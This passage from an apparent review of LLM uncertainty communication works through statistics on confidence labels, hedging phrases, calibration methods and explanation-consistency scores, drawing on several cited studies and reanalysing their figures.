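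The success rates fall in the right order, but that could be luck. A direct check is to shuffle the labels among the 300 explanations many times and count how often the shuffled labels separate faithful from unfaithful explanations as well as the real ones do. The real labels have an AUROC of 0.59, and fewer than 1 shuffle in 100 would match it, so the labels carry a little information about which explanations are faithful.

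Nearly all of that evidence comes from the high and medium labels. To compare two labels, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between them than to look at whether their separate intervals overlap. One standard method, due to Robert Newcombe, builds it from the two Wilson intervals. If p₁ is the higher success rate, l₁ its lower limit, p₂ the other rate and u₂ its upper limit, then the lower limit of the difference is

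(p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

The upper limit adds a similar term, using the other two ends of the intervals. For high and medium, the difference is 15 points with an interval of 3 to 27, so the two labels differ even though their separate intervals touch. For high and low, the difference is 20 points, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 41.5. Because it includes zero, these data don't show that the two labels differ. This difference is larger but less certain because only 20 cases have the low label.

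How many more low cases would settle it? Suppose the true rates really are 0.75 and 0.55, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The standard error of the difference then has to be about 0.20 / 2.8 = 0.071, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 95% interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving

0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / n = 0.071²

gives an n of about 60, so the audit needs roughly 40 more low cases. If the model uses "low" on one explanation in 15, as it did here, finding them means generating about 600 more explanations. Only the 40 with the low label need grading. Telling "low" from "medium" would be far harder: a true gap of five points would take about 1,500 cases under each label.

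Even if the gap is confirmed, the low label might not be useful. Of the 91 unfaithful explanations in the sample, 50 are labelled high and only 9 are labelled low. Discarding every low-labelled explanation would remove those 9 along with 11 faithful ones.

### When the labels fit one event and not another

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a large-scale audit of this kind. The 18 models labelled their confidence high, medium or low whenever they explained an answer. The researchers compared these labels with whether the answers were correct and with the predictors' gain in accuracy, the numerator of NSG.

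| Label | Share of predictions | Answer correct | Predictor right without explanation | Predictor right with explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 57.3% | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 |
| Medium | 58% | 58.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 |
| Low | 2% | 67.8% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 |

The labels did not work as a guide to whether answers were correct. Answers labelled high and medium were correct at almost the same rate, and those labelled low were correct about ten percentage points more often than either. The labels did track faithfulness, as measured by the gain, which was largest for high, smaller for medium and smallest for low. The low label had the smallest gain even though the predictors had the most room to improve on those answers.

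However, the gains for high and medium differ by only 1.7 points. The difference is statistically clear because, with hundreds of thousands of predictions, the interval around each gain is only about 0.2 points either way. But after reading the explanation, the predictor was right 79.4% of the time for high and 78.8% for medium, so the distinction is of little use to someone who only wants to know that accuracy.

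Pooling the 18 models also hides large differences between them. The next table gives each model's gain in points, with a dash where the model used the label in fewer than ten predictions.

| Model | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.8 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.3 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
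| GPT-5.2 | 11.5 | 9.1 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.8 | 8.6 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 13.5 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 12.8 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.7 | 12.1 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.5 | 11.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.4 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.5 | 13.8 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.4 | 12.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2 | 11.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2 | 10.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.7 | 5.6 | −1.6 |
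| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

All eight proprietary models (the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families) had a larger gain under "high" than under "medium". Five of the ten open models had a larger gain under "medium", but the intervals are far enough apart to make this clear only for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B. The researchers describe the results for the smaller open models as mixed. Size doesn't explain the pattern very well, since Gemma 3 4B has the expected order by a wide margin and Qwen3-32B, which is eight times larger, has no order.

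Results for the "low" label are erratic. For Gemma 3 4B, the gain was much larger when the label was "low" than when it was "high", and for GPT-5 nano the interval runs from 5 to 40 points. Four models hardly used the label, so the pooled "low" row covers a different mix of models from the other two rows. The surprising 67.8% may therefore reflect which models and questions produced low labels more than what the label means.

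One plausible reason a label would fit faithfulness better than correctness is that a short patient record omits much of what determines whether a cancer returns. A case can therefore look clear-cut by the model's own criteria and still turn out the other way. The same clear criteria would make the model's answer to a similar patient easier to predict. The study doesn't test this explanation.

### Clear and difficult inputs

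Labels are more reliable when the difficulty is visible in the text. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) gave GPT-4.1 comments that baseball fans had written after a game and asked it to guess each fan's rating of the day from 0 to 10. The model also labelled its confidence and quoted the evidence for its guess.

| Label | Predictions | Exactly right | Within one point | Average error |
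|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,166 | 50.4% | 81.5% | 0.87 points |
| Medium | 4,262 | 16.1% | 47.3% | 1.88 points |
| Low | 0 | – | – | – |

With samples this large, the Wilson intervals for being within one point are about 80% to 82% for "high" and 46% to 49% for "medium", so the difference between the labels is real and useful. The accuracy of "high" predictions still depends on the success rule, rising from half to four fifths when near misses count as correct.

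The prompt defined the labels by the quality of the evidence. "High" meant an explicit rating or clear sentiment, "medium" meant mixed or limited cues, and "low" meant an ambiguous text. Hong and colleagues therefore interpret the label as a measure of how clear the comment is. Clearer comments usually get more accurate predictions on this task, but not always. One fan explicitly rated two things, calling the experience a 10 and this particular game a 2. GPT-4.1 predicted 2 with high confidence, but the fan's actual rating was 10.

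The lowest label used was "medium", so a review queue for low-confidence predictions would have been empty. GPT-4.1 gave no rating for 20 to 25 comments in each run because it classed the evidence as insufficient. "Low" may have been the natural label for those comments.

A result like this doesn't carry over to another task, even for the same model. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks an answer from a fixed list and returns a numerical confidence. A confidence of 0.9 or more can be treated as a "high" label. On the median task, 81.5% of such answers were correct, and they made up 37.6% of all items. The researchers had preregistered a prediction of at least 85% correct.

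When the task was to classify empathy in conversations where people support each other, however, confident answers were right 38.3% of the time, against a base rate of 37.1%, so the confidence was practically uninformative. An average over the tasks would have hidden this. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend validating confidence separately for each concept that researchers want to measure.

### Labels that models rarely use

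Seven models did the same work on the laboratory records. For 1,097 records, van Weesep and colleagues compared the category each model chose, such as cell-based or organism-based, with the category in a database. The last column of the table covers six records from the detection-method task that an expert judged impossible to classify from the text.

| Model | Disagreement under "high" | Disagreement under "medium" | Labels on the six unclassifiable records |
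|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | At most 5% | 33% | 5 low, 1 failed answer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | At most 5% | 100% | 6 low |
| GPT-4o | At most 5% | Label not used | 6 low |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | At most 5% | Label not used | 6 low |
| Gemma 3 27B | At most 5% | Label not used | 6 low |
| Gemma 4 31B | At most 5% | Label not used | 3 low, 3 failed answers |
| Llama 3.3 70B | At most 5% | Label not used | 6 low |

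The high label appears reliable here, and its true error rate may be lower than the measured one. On 43 records, most of the models disagreed with the database, and on 17 of these their choice matched a second, more carefully checked source. Some of the apparent errors under "high" are therefore probably errors in the database. Disagreement under "high" was more common on the detection task, at up to 10%.

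The 100% disagreement rate for GPT-OSS 20B's "medium" labels rests on at most about 48 cases, because the model disagreed with the database on only about that many records in total. If it had used the label three times and disagreed each time, the Wilson interval for its agreement rate would still reach 56%. Five models never used "medium", so their scale had only two levels. A rule such as "review everything below high" would send very different numbers of records to a curator depending on the model.

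The low label worked well on the six unclassifiable records, which contained little more than a title. All 38 answers the models returned for them were labeled "low". The expert also reviewed five records that did describe a procedure. The models labeled almost all their answers on these "high", even on a record where they split evenly between two methods. In this small sample, "low" meant that the text was missing, so it doesn't cover cases where a model misreads the text or misapplies a definition.

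van Weesep and colleagues propose using the labels together with a second source. A curator would accept high-confidence answers that agree with the more carefully checked database, review the evidence for high-confidence answers that disagree with it, and take over the low-confidence ones. That is safer than relying on the label alone, but it only works for records that already have a trustworthy second label.

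### Corrupted inputs

A label can match outcomes on ordinary inputs and still rank cases in reverse order on unusual ones. The narratives in *Quality Without Usefulness* explained forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs by replacing the previous weeks' consumption with implausibly low values in the cold season and implausibly high ones in the warm season. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, acting as readers, then decided whether each forecast was reliable and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

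The study therefore measured the two language models' confidence only as readers of the narratives, although they also wrote them. The forecasting model didn't output any confidence level.

The readers also answered other questions about the forecasts, and the share of right answers at a given confidence level differed from question to question. The table gives this share for the three highest levels.

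| Question and material | Confidence 3 | Confidence 4 | Confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way will the forecast move? (with narrative) | 24% of 38 | 63% of 164 | 71% of 38 |
| How large is the error? (basic data only) | 53% of 62 | 20% of 41 | – |
| Is it reliable? (normal inputs, no narrative) | 67% of 3 | 96% of 116 | 100% of 1 |
| Is it reliable? (corrupted inputs, no narrative) | 84% of 19 | 17% of 98 | 100% of 1 |
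| Is it reliable? (corrupted inputs, with narrative) | 58% of 24 | 10% of 215 | – |

On corrupted inputs, the readers were usually wrong when they gave a confidence of 4 and usually right when they gave a 3. This happened even without the narratives, so the narratives didn't cause it. But they did make detection worse overall, reducing the share of corrupted cases that readers recognised from 30% to 15%.

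The right answer for every corrupted case was "unreliable", but the readers mostly called the forecasts reliable, with a confidence of 4. They were less confident the few times they spotted a problem. On normal inputs, the same habit of calling forecasts reliable made them right 96% of the time.

Mixing two very different readers may contribute to the reversal, but the published counts show that it can't be the whole explanation. Without a narrative, DeepSeek-R1 recognised 33 of its 60 corrupted cases and GPT-4o only 3 of 60, and GPT-4o generally reported higher confidence. The readers gave a confidence of 3 or less in 21 of these judgements, and 18 of the 21 were right. At least 15 of those 18 must be DeepSeek-R1's, since GPT-4o was right only three times in total. DeepSeek-R1 alone was therefore right at least 83% of the time at a confidence of 3 or below, and at most 43% of the time above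 that.

The question about the size of the error also shows a reversal, and nobody had corrupted those inputs, so unusual data isn't the only possible cause, though it is the hardest to catch. Suppose one input in 20 is corrupted and the readers behave as they did without a narrative. Answers given with a confidence of 4 would then be right about 92% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on the corrupted inputs. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure would approve the rating. To find the problem, the auditor has to include enough such inputs on purpose and report their success rate separately.

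## Translating words of certainty into probabilities

Labels such as "high" and "medium" come from a short list, but in ordinary prose a model expresses doubt with hedges such as "probably", "I believe" or "it is likely that", which have no fixed scale. Suppose a model writes that a pump failed "probably because of a worn seal", and readers take "probably" to mean about 70%. In 20 more runs, the model names a worn seal as the cause 17 times, which suggests an internal confidence of 85%. Engineers open 100 pumps for which the model gave a "probably" explanation and find that the explanation is right for 50 of them.

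With these invented numbers, readers take "probably" to mean a probability 15 points below the model's internal confidence and 20 points above its accuracy. Changing it to "very likely" would match the internal confidence more closely but mislead readers more. Reader interpretation, internal confidence and accuracy therefore need separate measurements.

### What readers hear

To find out what a phrase means to readers, researchers ask people to put a number on it. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, the lowest being a refusal to answer. They sampled 10,000 of these sentences, and five online workers rated how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100, regardless of whether it was true. Each survey included five sentences that experts had already rated,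 and the researchers rejected surveys whose ratings of those sentences differed too much from the experts' ratings.

They then looked for workers who always gave refusals a zero, as instructed. For each level of confidence, they discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' mean. This left only 1,622 sentences with three or more ratings, and they averaged those ratings to get each sentence's score.

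The researchers also trained a confidence mapper, a small language model that predicts a sentence's score. Its typical error on the 1,622 sentences was about 7 points, compared with about 13.5 when GPT-5 rated the sentences directly. It runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost.

These figures probably make hedges look more precise than they are. The filter removed much of the disagreement between readers, and the instructions had already given workers example values of 60 for "I believe" and 30 for "it might have been". Tao and colleagues accept that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". The mapper predicts an average reading, which may be far from what a particular person understands.

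In an earlier study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how such wording affects trust in explanations. They showed 301 people explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence. They overestimated accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and added wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Tests of hedging therefore have to keep the length of explanations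 constant to isolate the effect of the wording.

A hedge can also have less effect in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so Japanese readers may treat it as a weaker sign of uncertainty. A table of phrases and probabilities built from English ratings therefore needs new ratings before anyone uses it in another language.

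Earlier research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements even more than on statements with words such as "definitely", so a sentence without a hedge isn't neutral.

### Whether the wording matches internal confidence

Researchers call the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence "faithful confidence expression" or "faithful calibration". This is different from the faithfulness of an explanation, because a model could express its confidence accurately and still give a false account of its reasons.

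Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured it in models that write long chains of reasoning. For each step s, they compared decisiveness D(s), which is how sure the text sounds, with an estimate of internal confidence C(s):

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

A language model judged decisiveness using examples based on human ratings. For the invented pump explanation, F is 1 − |0.70 − 0.85| = 0.85, even though only half of such explanations are right.

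Nobody can observe internal confidence directly, so the researchers used three estimators. The first combines word probabilities with the network's internal activity. The second, DeepConf, uses only word probabilities. The third has the model write the same step ten more times and counts how many versions are consistent with the original. The study covered seven models and five datasets in mathematics, science, law, multi-step reasoning and expert-level general questions.

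The estimators gave different results for the same reasoning text. On competition mathematics, the text of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had an average decisiveness of 0.83. Its internal confidence was 0.76 by the first estimator, 0.91 by DeepConf and 0.73 by resampling. The model sounded too sure according to the first estimator and resampling, but not sure enough according to DeepConf. It ranked above the larger QwQ-32B on the first estimator and DeepConf, and below it on resampling.

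Part of this disagreement comes from scale, because DeepConf divides a raw score by eight and caps the result at 1. But the rankings also differed, and those don't depend on scale. Across whole reasoning texts, the rank correlation with decisiveness was 0.63 for DeepConf and 0.10 for resampling. A claim that a model "says what it believes" therefore means little unless we know which estimator was used.

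For these two models, the overall scores lay between about 0.65 and 0.79. These scores average F across the range of internal confidence, so text can score well even if its decisiveness doesn't vary with confidence. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, text with a constant decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.75. If the range is narrower, constant decisiveness in the middle of it scores even higher.

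Training on long reasoning texts worsened the match between decisiveness and internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote with more hesitation and self-questioning after this training, and its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence by the first estimator rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Gani and colleagues also tried prompts that had helped other models express their confidence. These raised accuracy but left the match almost unchanged on average.

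Judging models by human meanings could overlook that a model might use "perhaps" in its own way, but consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how few of the model's other answers contradicted that sentence. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over every sentence in which the model used the phrase, and they treated the average as the phrase's meaning for that model on that task.

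These meanings were fairly accurate on new questions from the same task, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16 across models. On other tasks the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. The phrases also had similar averages within each task, so they did little to distinguish high internal confidence from low.

For most models, whether there is a hedge is more informative than which hedge it is. The order of the phrases looked more stable between tasks when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it didn't fall at all for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

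### Whether the wording matches accuracy

Someone who wants to act on an explanation mainly needs to know how often explanations worded with that degree of certainty are right. Rathi and colleagues asked three models multiple-choice questions in five languages and had them add an expression of certainty or doubt to their answers. Of the confidently worded answers, 15% were wrong for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama-3.1-70B and 49% for Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy of the two Llama models varied little with how strongly they worded their answers.

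Asking a model to hedge when unsure can help. Tao and colleagues tried this on short factual questions and converted the hedges into numbers with their mapper. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's ECE stayed at 0.47 and its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The AUROC counts a refusal as zero confidence, so some of Claude's gain may come from saying "I don't know" more often.

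A mapper that gives each sentence one number leaves out the range of meanings readers attach to it. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β). The sum α + β is called the concentration, and for a given mean, a higher concentration makes the curve narrower. If "probably" is Beta(14, 6), its mean is 0.70, and about two thirds of the area under the curve lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

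This requires a small change to the ECE. Instead of placing each case in one bin, one divides it among the bins according to the curve. If wᵢₖ is the share of case i's curve that falls in bin k, and yᵢ is the outcome (1 or 0), the share of true cases in the bin is

aₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢₖ

A case of "probably" then counts as two thirds of a case in the bin between 0.6 and 0.8. The same fraction is used to calculate the bin's average confidence and its weight in the final sum.

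The researchers applied this to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one hospital. They treated the X-ray report as the forecast and the more detailed CT report as the ground truth, and they took the curves from a survey of 142 radiologists. Findings that radiologists called "possible" tended to be present more often than the word implied, and those they called "likely" less often.

A writer can't make "likely" slightly less certain in a medical report, so the method recommends different phrases. For every pair of phrases, it calculates how much the ECE would change if the second replaced the first. It then finds the set of replacements that reduces ECE the most, with a penalty for changing how often each phrase appears overall. It can recommend replacing a phrase only some of the time, such as using "maybe" instead of "likely" in 30% of cases. For fluid in the lungs, it recommended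 "may" in place of "present" and "likely".

Wang and colleagues warn that turning every "present" into "maybe" could improve calibration while making the reports much less informative. They haven't tested whether radiologists would accept advice to change their wording or be able to follow it.

The method also works for language models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reduced ECE from 0.22 to 0.10 for GPT-4o, from 0.25 to 0.04 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.28 to 0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On easier science questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already well calibrated, and the method made their calibration slightly worse. Ordinary recalibration did about as well, but this method has the advantage of outputting a phrase instead of a number.

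These results depend on whose meanings the curves represent. GPT-4o's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.37 with phrases and meanings from a survey of 123 people, mostly students, and 0.26 with phrases and meanings that GPT-4o had written itself. The researchers prefer GPT-4o's list because it gives better calibration. But readers have never seen that list, so the lower ECE isn't evidence that they would be less misled.

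### Rewriting the hedge

Hedges often come in combinations, as in "I'm not certain, but it was probably the seal", and a method that swaps single phrases can't handle these well. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the whole answer instead. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a lexicon of hedges. A language model puts each hedge into 20 sentences that nobody can check, such as "It rains tomorrow". Three small models then rate how confident each sentence sounds, three times each, and the researchers fit a Beta distribution to the ratings.
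2. Estimate a Beta distribution for the answer to be corrected, from its wording, its word probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
3. Recalibrate the mean with a function fitted on answers known to be right or wrong, and leave the concentration unchanged.
4. Find the 30 hedges in the lexicon with the closest means, then keep the five whose curves are closest in shape.
5. Give those five hedges to a language model, which rewrites the answer without changing its content.

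To return to the pump, suppose the wording of the explanation gives Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 0.70 and a concentration of 20. The recalibration function works on log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and has two fitted constants, w and b:

logit(new mean) = w · logit(old mean) + b

With w = 1 and b = −0.85, the right-hand side is 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, so the new mean is 0.50. Keeping the concentration at 20 gives Beta(10, 10).

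Suppose the lexicon contains "may" as Beta(9, 9) and "possibly" as Beta(2, 2). Both have a mean of 0.50, but readers disagree much more about "possibly". The method compares curves by the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. That distance is about 0.005 for "may" and 0.10 for "possibly", so the new sentence reads "the pump may have failed because of a worn seal", which matches the 50 correct explanations out of 100.

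But if the score depends only on the wording, rewriting replaces every "probably" with the same new phrase and doesn't separate the 50 right explanations from the 50 wrong ones. Agreement among sampled answers can differ between two explanations that both contain "probably", so using it as the score can lead to different phrases. This may be why sampled agreement worked best in the study. Across five open models and three sets of questions, rewriting reduced the average ECE on new questions from the same sets by 45% to 59% with sampled agreement, and by 38% to 43% with wording alone.

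The lexicon also helped. When the researchers gave the rewriting model the target distribution without suggested hedges, its wording followed the target less closely.

The three small models that rated the lexicon also read the rewritten answers in the final test, in place of people, so any quirks they have would affect both the lexicon and the test results. Their ratings correlated strongly with human ratings (0.85) on the dataset from Tao and colleagues, but their prompt included reference ratings from the same source. A trial with human readers would be much stronger evidence.

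### When the model already has the number

A language model that describes another system's prediction has an easier task, because it only has to choose words for a probability it has been given. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this. Each prompt listed 100 probabilities, as if from a system that predicts floods, cancer or sightings of the northern lights. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

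The consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated, identical prompts that produced the same phrase. The calibration score looks at pairs of cases that received different phrases. A pair earns 1 point if the case with the stronger phrase has the higher true value, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. If J is the total, M is the number of pairs and g is the number of phrases the model used at least once, then

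score = (J / M) · log(g) / log(7)

| Model | Likelihood calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty calibration | Uncertainty consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
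| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Most models were fairly consistent, but only GPT-5.4 came close to a perfect score on likelihood, and no model exceeded 0.40 on uncertainty. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for example, nearly always repeated its phrase for likelihood, but the phrases had little relation to the probabilities.

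The calibration score measures how many of the seven phrases a model uses and whether it puts them in the right order, but not whether each phrase fits its probability. A model that used all seven in the right order would score close to 1 even if it called a 25% chance "about as likely as not". The researchers therefore also compared the phrases with published probability ranges. GPT-5.4's average error was 0.08, while the average errors of seven other models ranged from 0.24 to 0.41.

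The low scores on uncertainty partly reflect a penalty for using few phrases, since the models used a narrow set of middling ones. A model that ordered every pair correctly with only two phrases would score 0.36, while one that picked at random among all seven would score 0.50 on average.

The certainty scores also depend on the choice of ground truth. The researchers defined certainty by a sample-size parameter of the distribution that generated the 100 probabilities, but the spread of those probabilities also depends on how likely the event is. With a sample size of 50, the standard deviation is about 0.07 for an event near 45% and half that for an event near 5%. A model can reasonably call a prediction certain when the probabilities it is given are tightly clustered. When the researchers scored the phrases against the spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score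 on likelihood, and four models exceeded 0.40.

Stating the key parameters in the prompt didn't improve the scores, which suggests that the models' errors come more from the choice of words than from the statistics. Choosing the words doesn't require a language model, because a program can look up the phrase for a given probability in a fixed table and insert it into the text.

### Showing a number, a phrase or both

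None of these studies compared the decisions the same readers made when given numbers, phrases or both, so any advice rests on indirect evidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people with weak numerical skills often misread probabilities, while words are easier to grasp but mean different things to different people. Models also differ in whether their stated numbers or their hedges better separate right answers from wrong ones. In tests by Tao and colleagues, numbers worked better for GPT-5, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.53 for hedges, while hedges worked better for Claude Sonnet 4, with 0.82 against 0.49 for numbers.

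If someone has checked the probability against outcomes, a sensible default for a general reader is to show both the phrase and the number, as in "likely (about 70%)". The number limits how differently readers can interpret the phrase. A number alone is enough for a specialist or a program that has to compare the risk with a threshold, for example when the rule is to inspect any pump with more than a 10% chance of failure.

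A phrase without a number is appropriate when the data support only a rough distinction. If 30 of 50 checked explanations were right, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, so "60%" would overstate the precision. The phrase should come from a short list that the intended readers have rated in their own language.

If nobody has checked the model's accuracy on the task, it is better to tell readers that the explanation's accuracy is unknown than to remove the model's numbers and hedges. Readers tend to trust a plain statement even more than a hedged one.

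## Estimating uncertainty by sampling and rephrasing

Labels and hedges both come from a single output. A consistency score instead measures how much a model's explanations agree when it explains the same answer several times. If a model gives a worn seal as the cause of a pump failure in all ten runs, that explanation seems safer to trust than one that appears in only four. Computing the score requires only the model's text output, and it doesn't depend on the model's rating of its own work. Testing is needed to show whether the score tracks correctness or faithfulness.

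Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) ran an early test on explanations in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. They tested three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on 100 questions from each of five datasets, three of math word problems and two of common-sense questions. They began with verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states in its output. In one prompt, they asked the model to divide 100 points among the words of the question by importance and state its confidence in the result. In another, they asked it to state its confidence in each step of its reasoning. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% and was close to 100% for nearly every explanation, so it could hardly separate good explanations from bad ones.

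The researchers then generated alternative explanations in two ways. In the first, InstructGPT wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the model under test explained its answer to each one. The published examples change the wording only slightly, such as "How many peaches does Steven possess?" for "How many peaches does Steven have?" In the second, the model explained its answer to the original question five times at a temperature of 1, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words.

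### Word agreement and step agreement

For lists of important words, the measure counts the words that appear at the same rank in both lists. If k is the length of the lists, which was three in the study, then

word agreement = (number of words with the same rank in both lists) / k

Suppose one list is "peaches, fewer, Steven" and the other is "peaches, Steven, fewer". Only "peaches" has the same rank in both lists, so the agreement is 1/3. The 2023 version of the paper also mentions a measure that ignores order, which would give 1 because the lists contain the same words.

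For chains of reasoning, the measure counts the steps that have a counterpart in the other chain. If chain A has N steps and chain B has M steps, then

step agreement = [Σᵢ maxⱼ E(aᵢ, bⱼ) + Σⱼ maxᵢ E(aᵢ, bⱼ)] / (N + M)

Here E is 1 if a separate, smaller language model classifies the two steps as entailing each other, and 0 otherwise. The next table compares two invented answers to a question from the study: Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven. How many does Steven have?

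| Chain | Step | Counterpart in the other chain |
|---|---|---|
| A | Jake has 17 peaches | Yes |
| A | Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake | Yes |
| A | Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches | No |
| B | Jake has 17 peaches | Yes |
| B | Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven | Yes |
| B | So Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake | Yes |
| B | Steven has 17 − 11 = 6 peaches | No |

Two of the three steps in chain A and three of the four in chain B have a counterpart in the other chain, so the agreement is 5/7, or about 0.71, even though the chains reach different answers. Every step counts equally, so a shared restatement of the question raises the score as much as agreement on the step that decides the answer.

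The final score for an explanation is its average agreement with all the alternatives. The paper calls this score "uncertainty", but a higher score means less uncertainty, and a score of 1 means that every alternative agrees with the original.

### What the early results support

Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations are more certain for correct answers than for wrong ones. They illustrate this with GPT-3.5, but their appendix gives much weaker support. For each of two models, they ran ten t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would easily produce. The tests cover five datasets and both ways of generating alternatives. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten differences is significant at the usual 5% level, and three are in the opposite direction to the one reported. For InstructGPT, four are significant, all on mathematical problems, and three of those would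 remain significant after a standard correction for running ten tests.

On the common-sense questions, neither model shows a significant difference, and five of the eight differences are in the opposite direction from the one claimed. The version published in 2024 contains the same table. With only 100 questions per dataset, the tests could easily miss a modest effect, so they don't show that agreement is useless. The results support the claim for InstructGPT on mathematics but are inconclusive elsewhere.

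The other main claim is that more certain explanations are more faithful. For reasoning chains, the researchers measured faithfulness by early answering. They cut the chain off after each step and had the model answer from the steps up to that point. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step, the later steps probably weren't needed, and the chain counts as less faithful. The researchers plotted one faithfulness value per dataset against average agreement for InstructGPT.

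The claim therefore rests on five points from one model, and the researchers say the relationship holds for four of the five datasets. They give no correlation coefficient in the text. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The datasets also differ in difficulty and subject, which could affect both quantities. Even a perfect correlation across datasets wouldn't show that agreement can be used to identify unfaithful explanations within a dataset.

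For word lists, the faithfulness test replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the synonyms took the same ranks in a new list. It scored the match with the same formula as the agreement score. A model whose lists change with every small rewording will score badly on both measures, so some of the correlation between them comes from how they are defined.

### Weighting explanations by how well they fit the question

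Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use a set of explanations to estimate confidence in an answer. They reason that an answer deserves confidence if the plausible explanations lead to it and no other answer has a plausible explanation. For a multiple-choice question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes several explanations, five in the main experiments.
2. For each explanation eₙ, the model judges whether it is correct given the question. The probability of "true" becomes the weight ρₙ.
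3. The model receives the question together with eₙ, and the method records the probability of each answer option.
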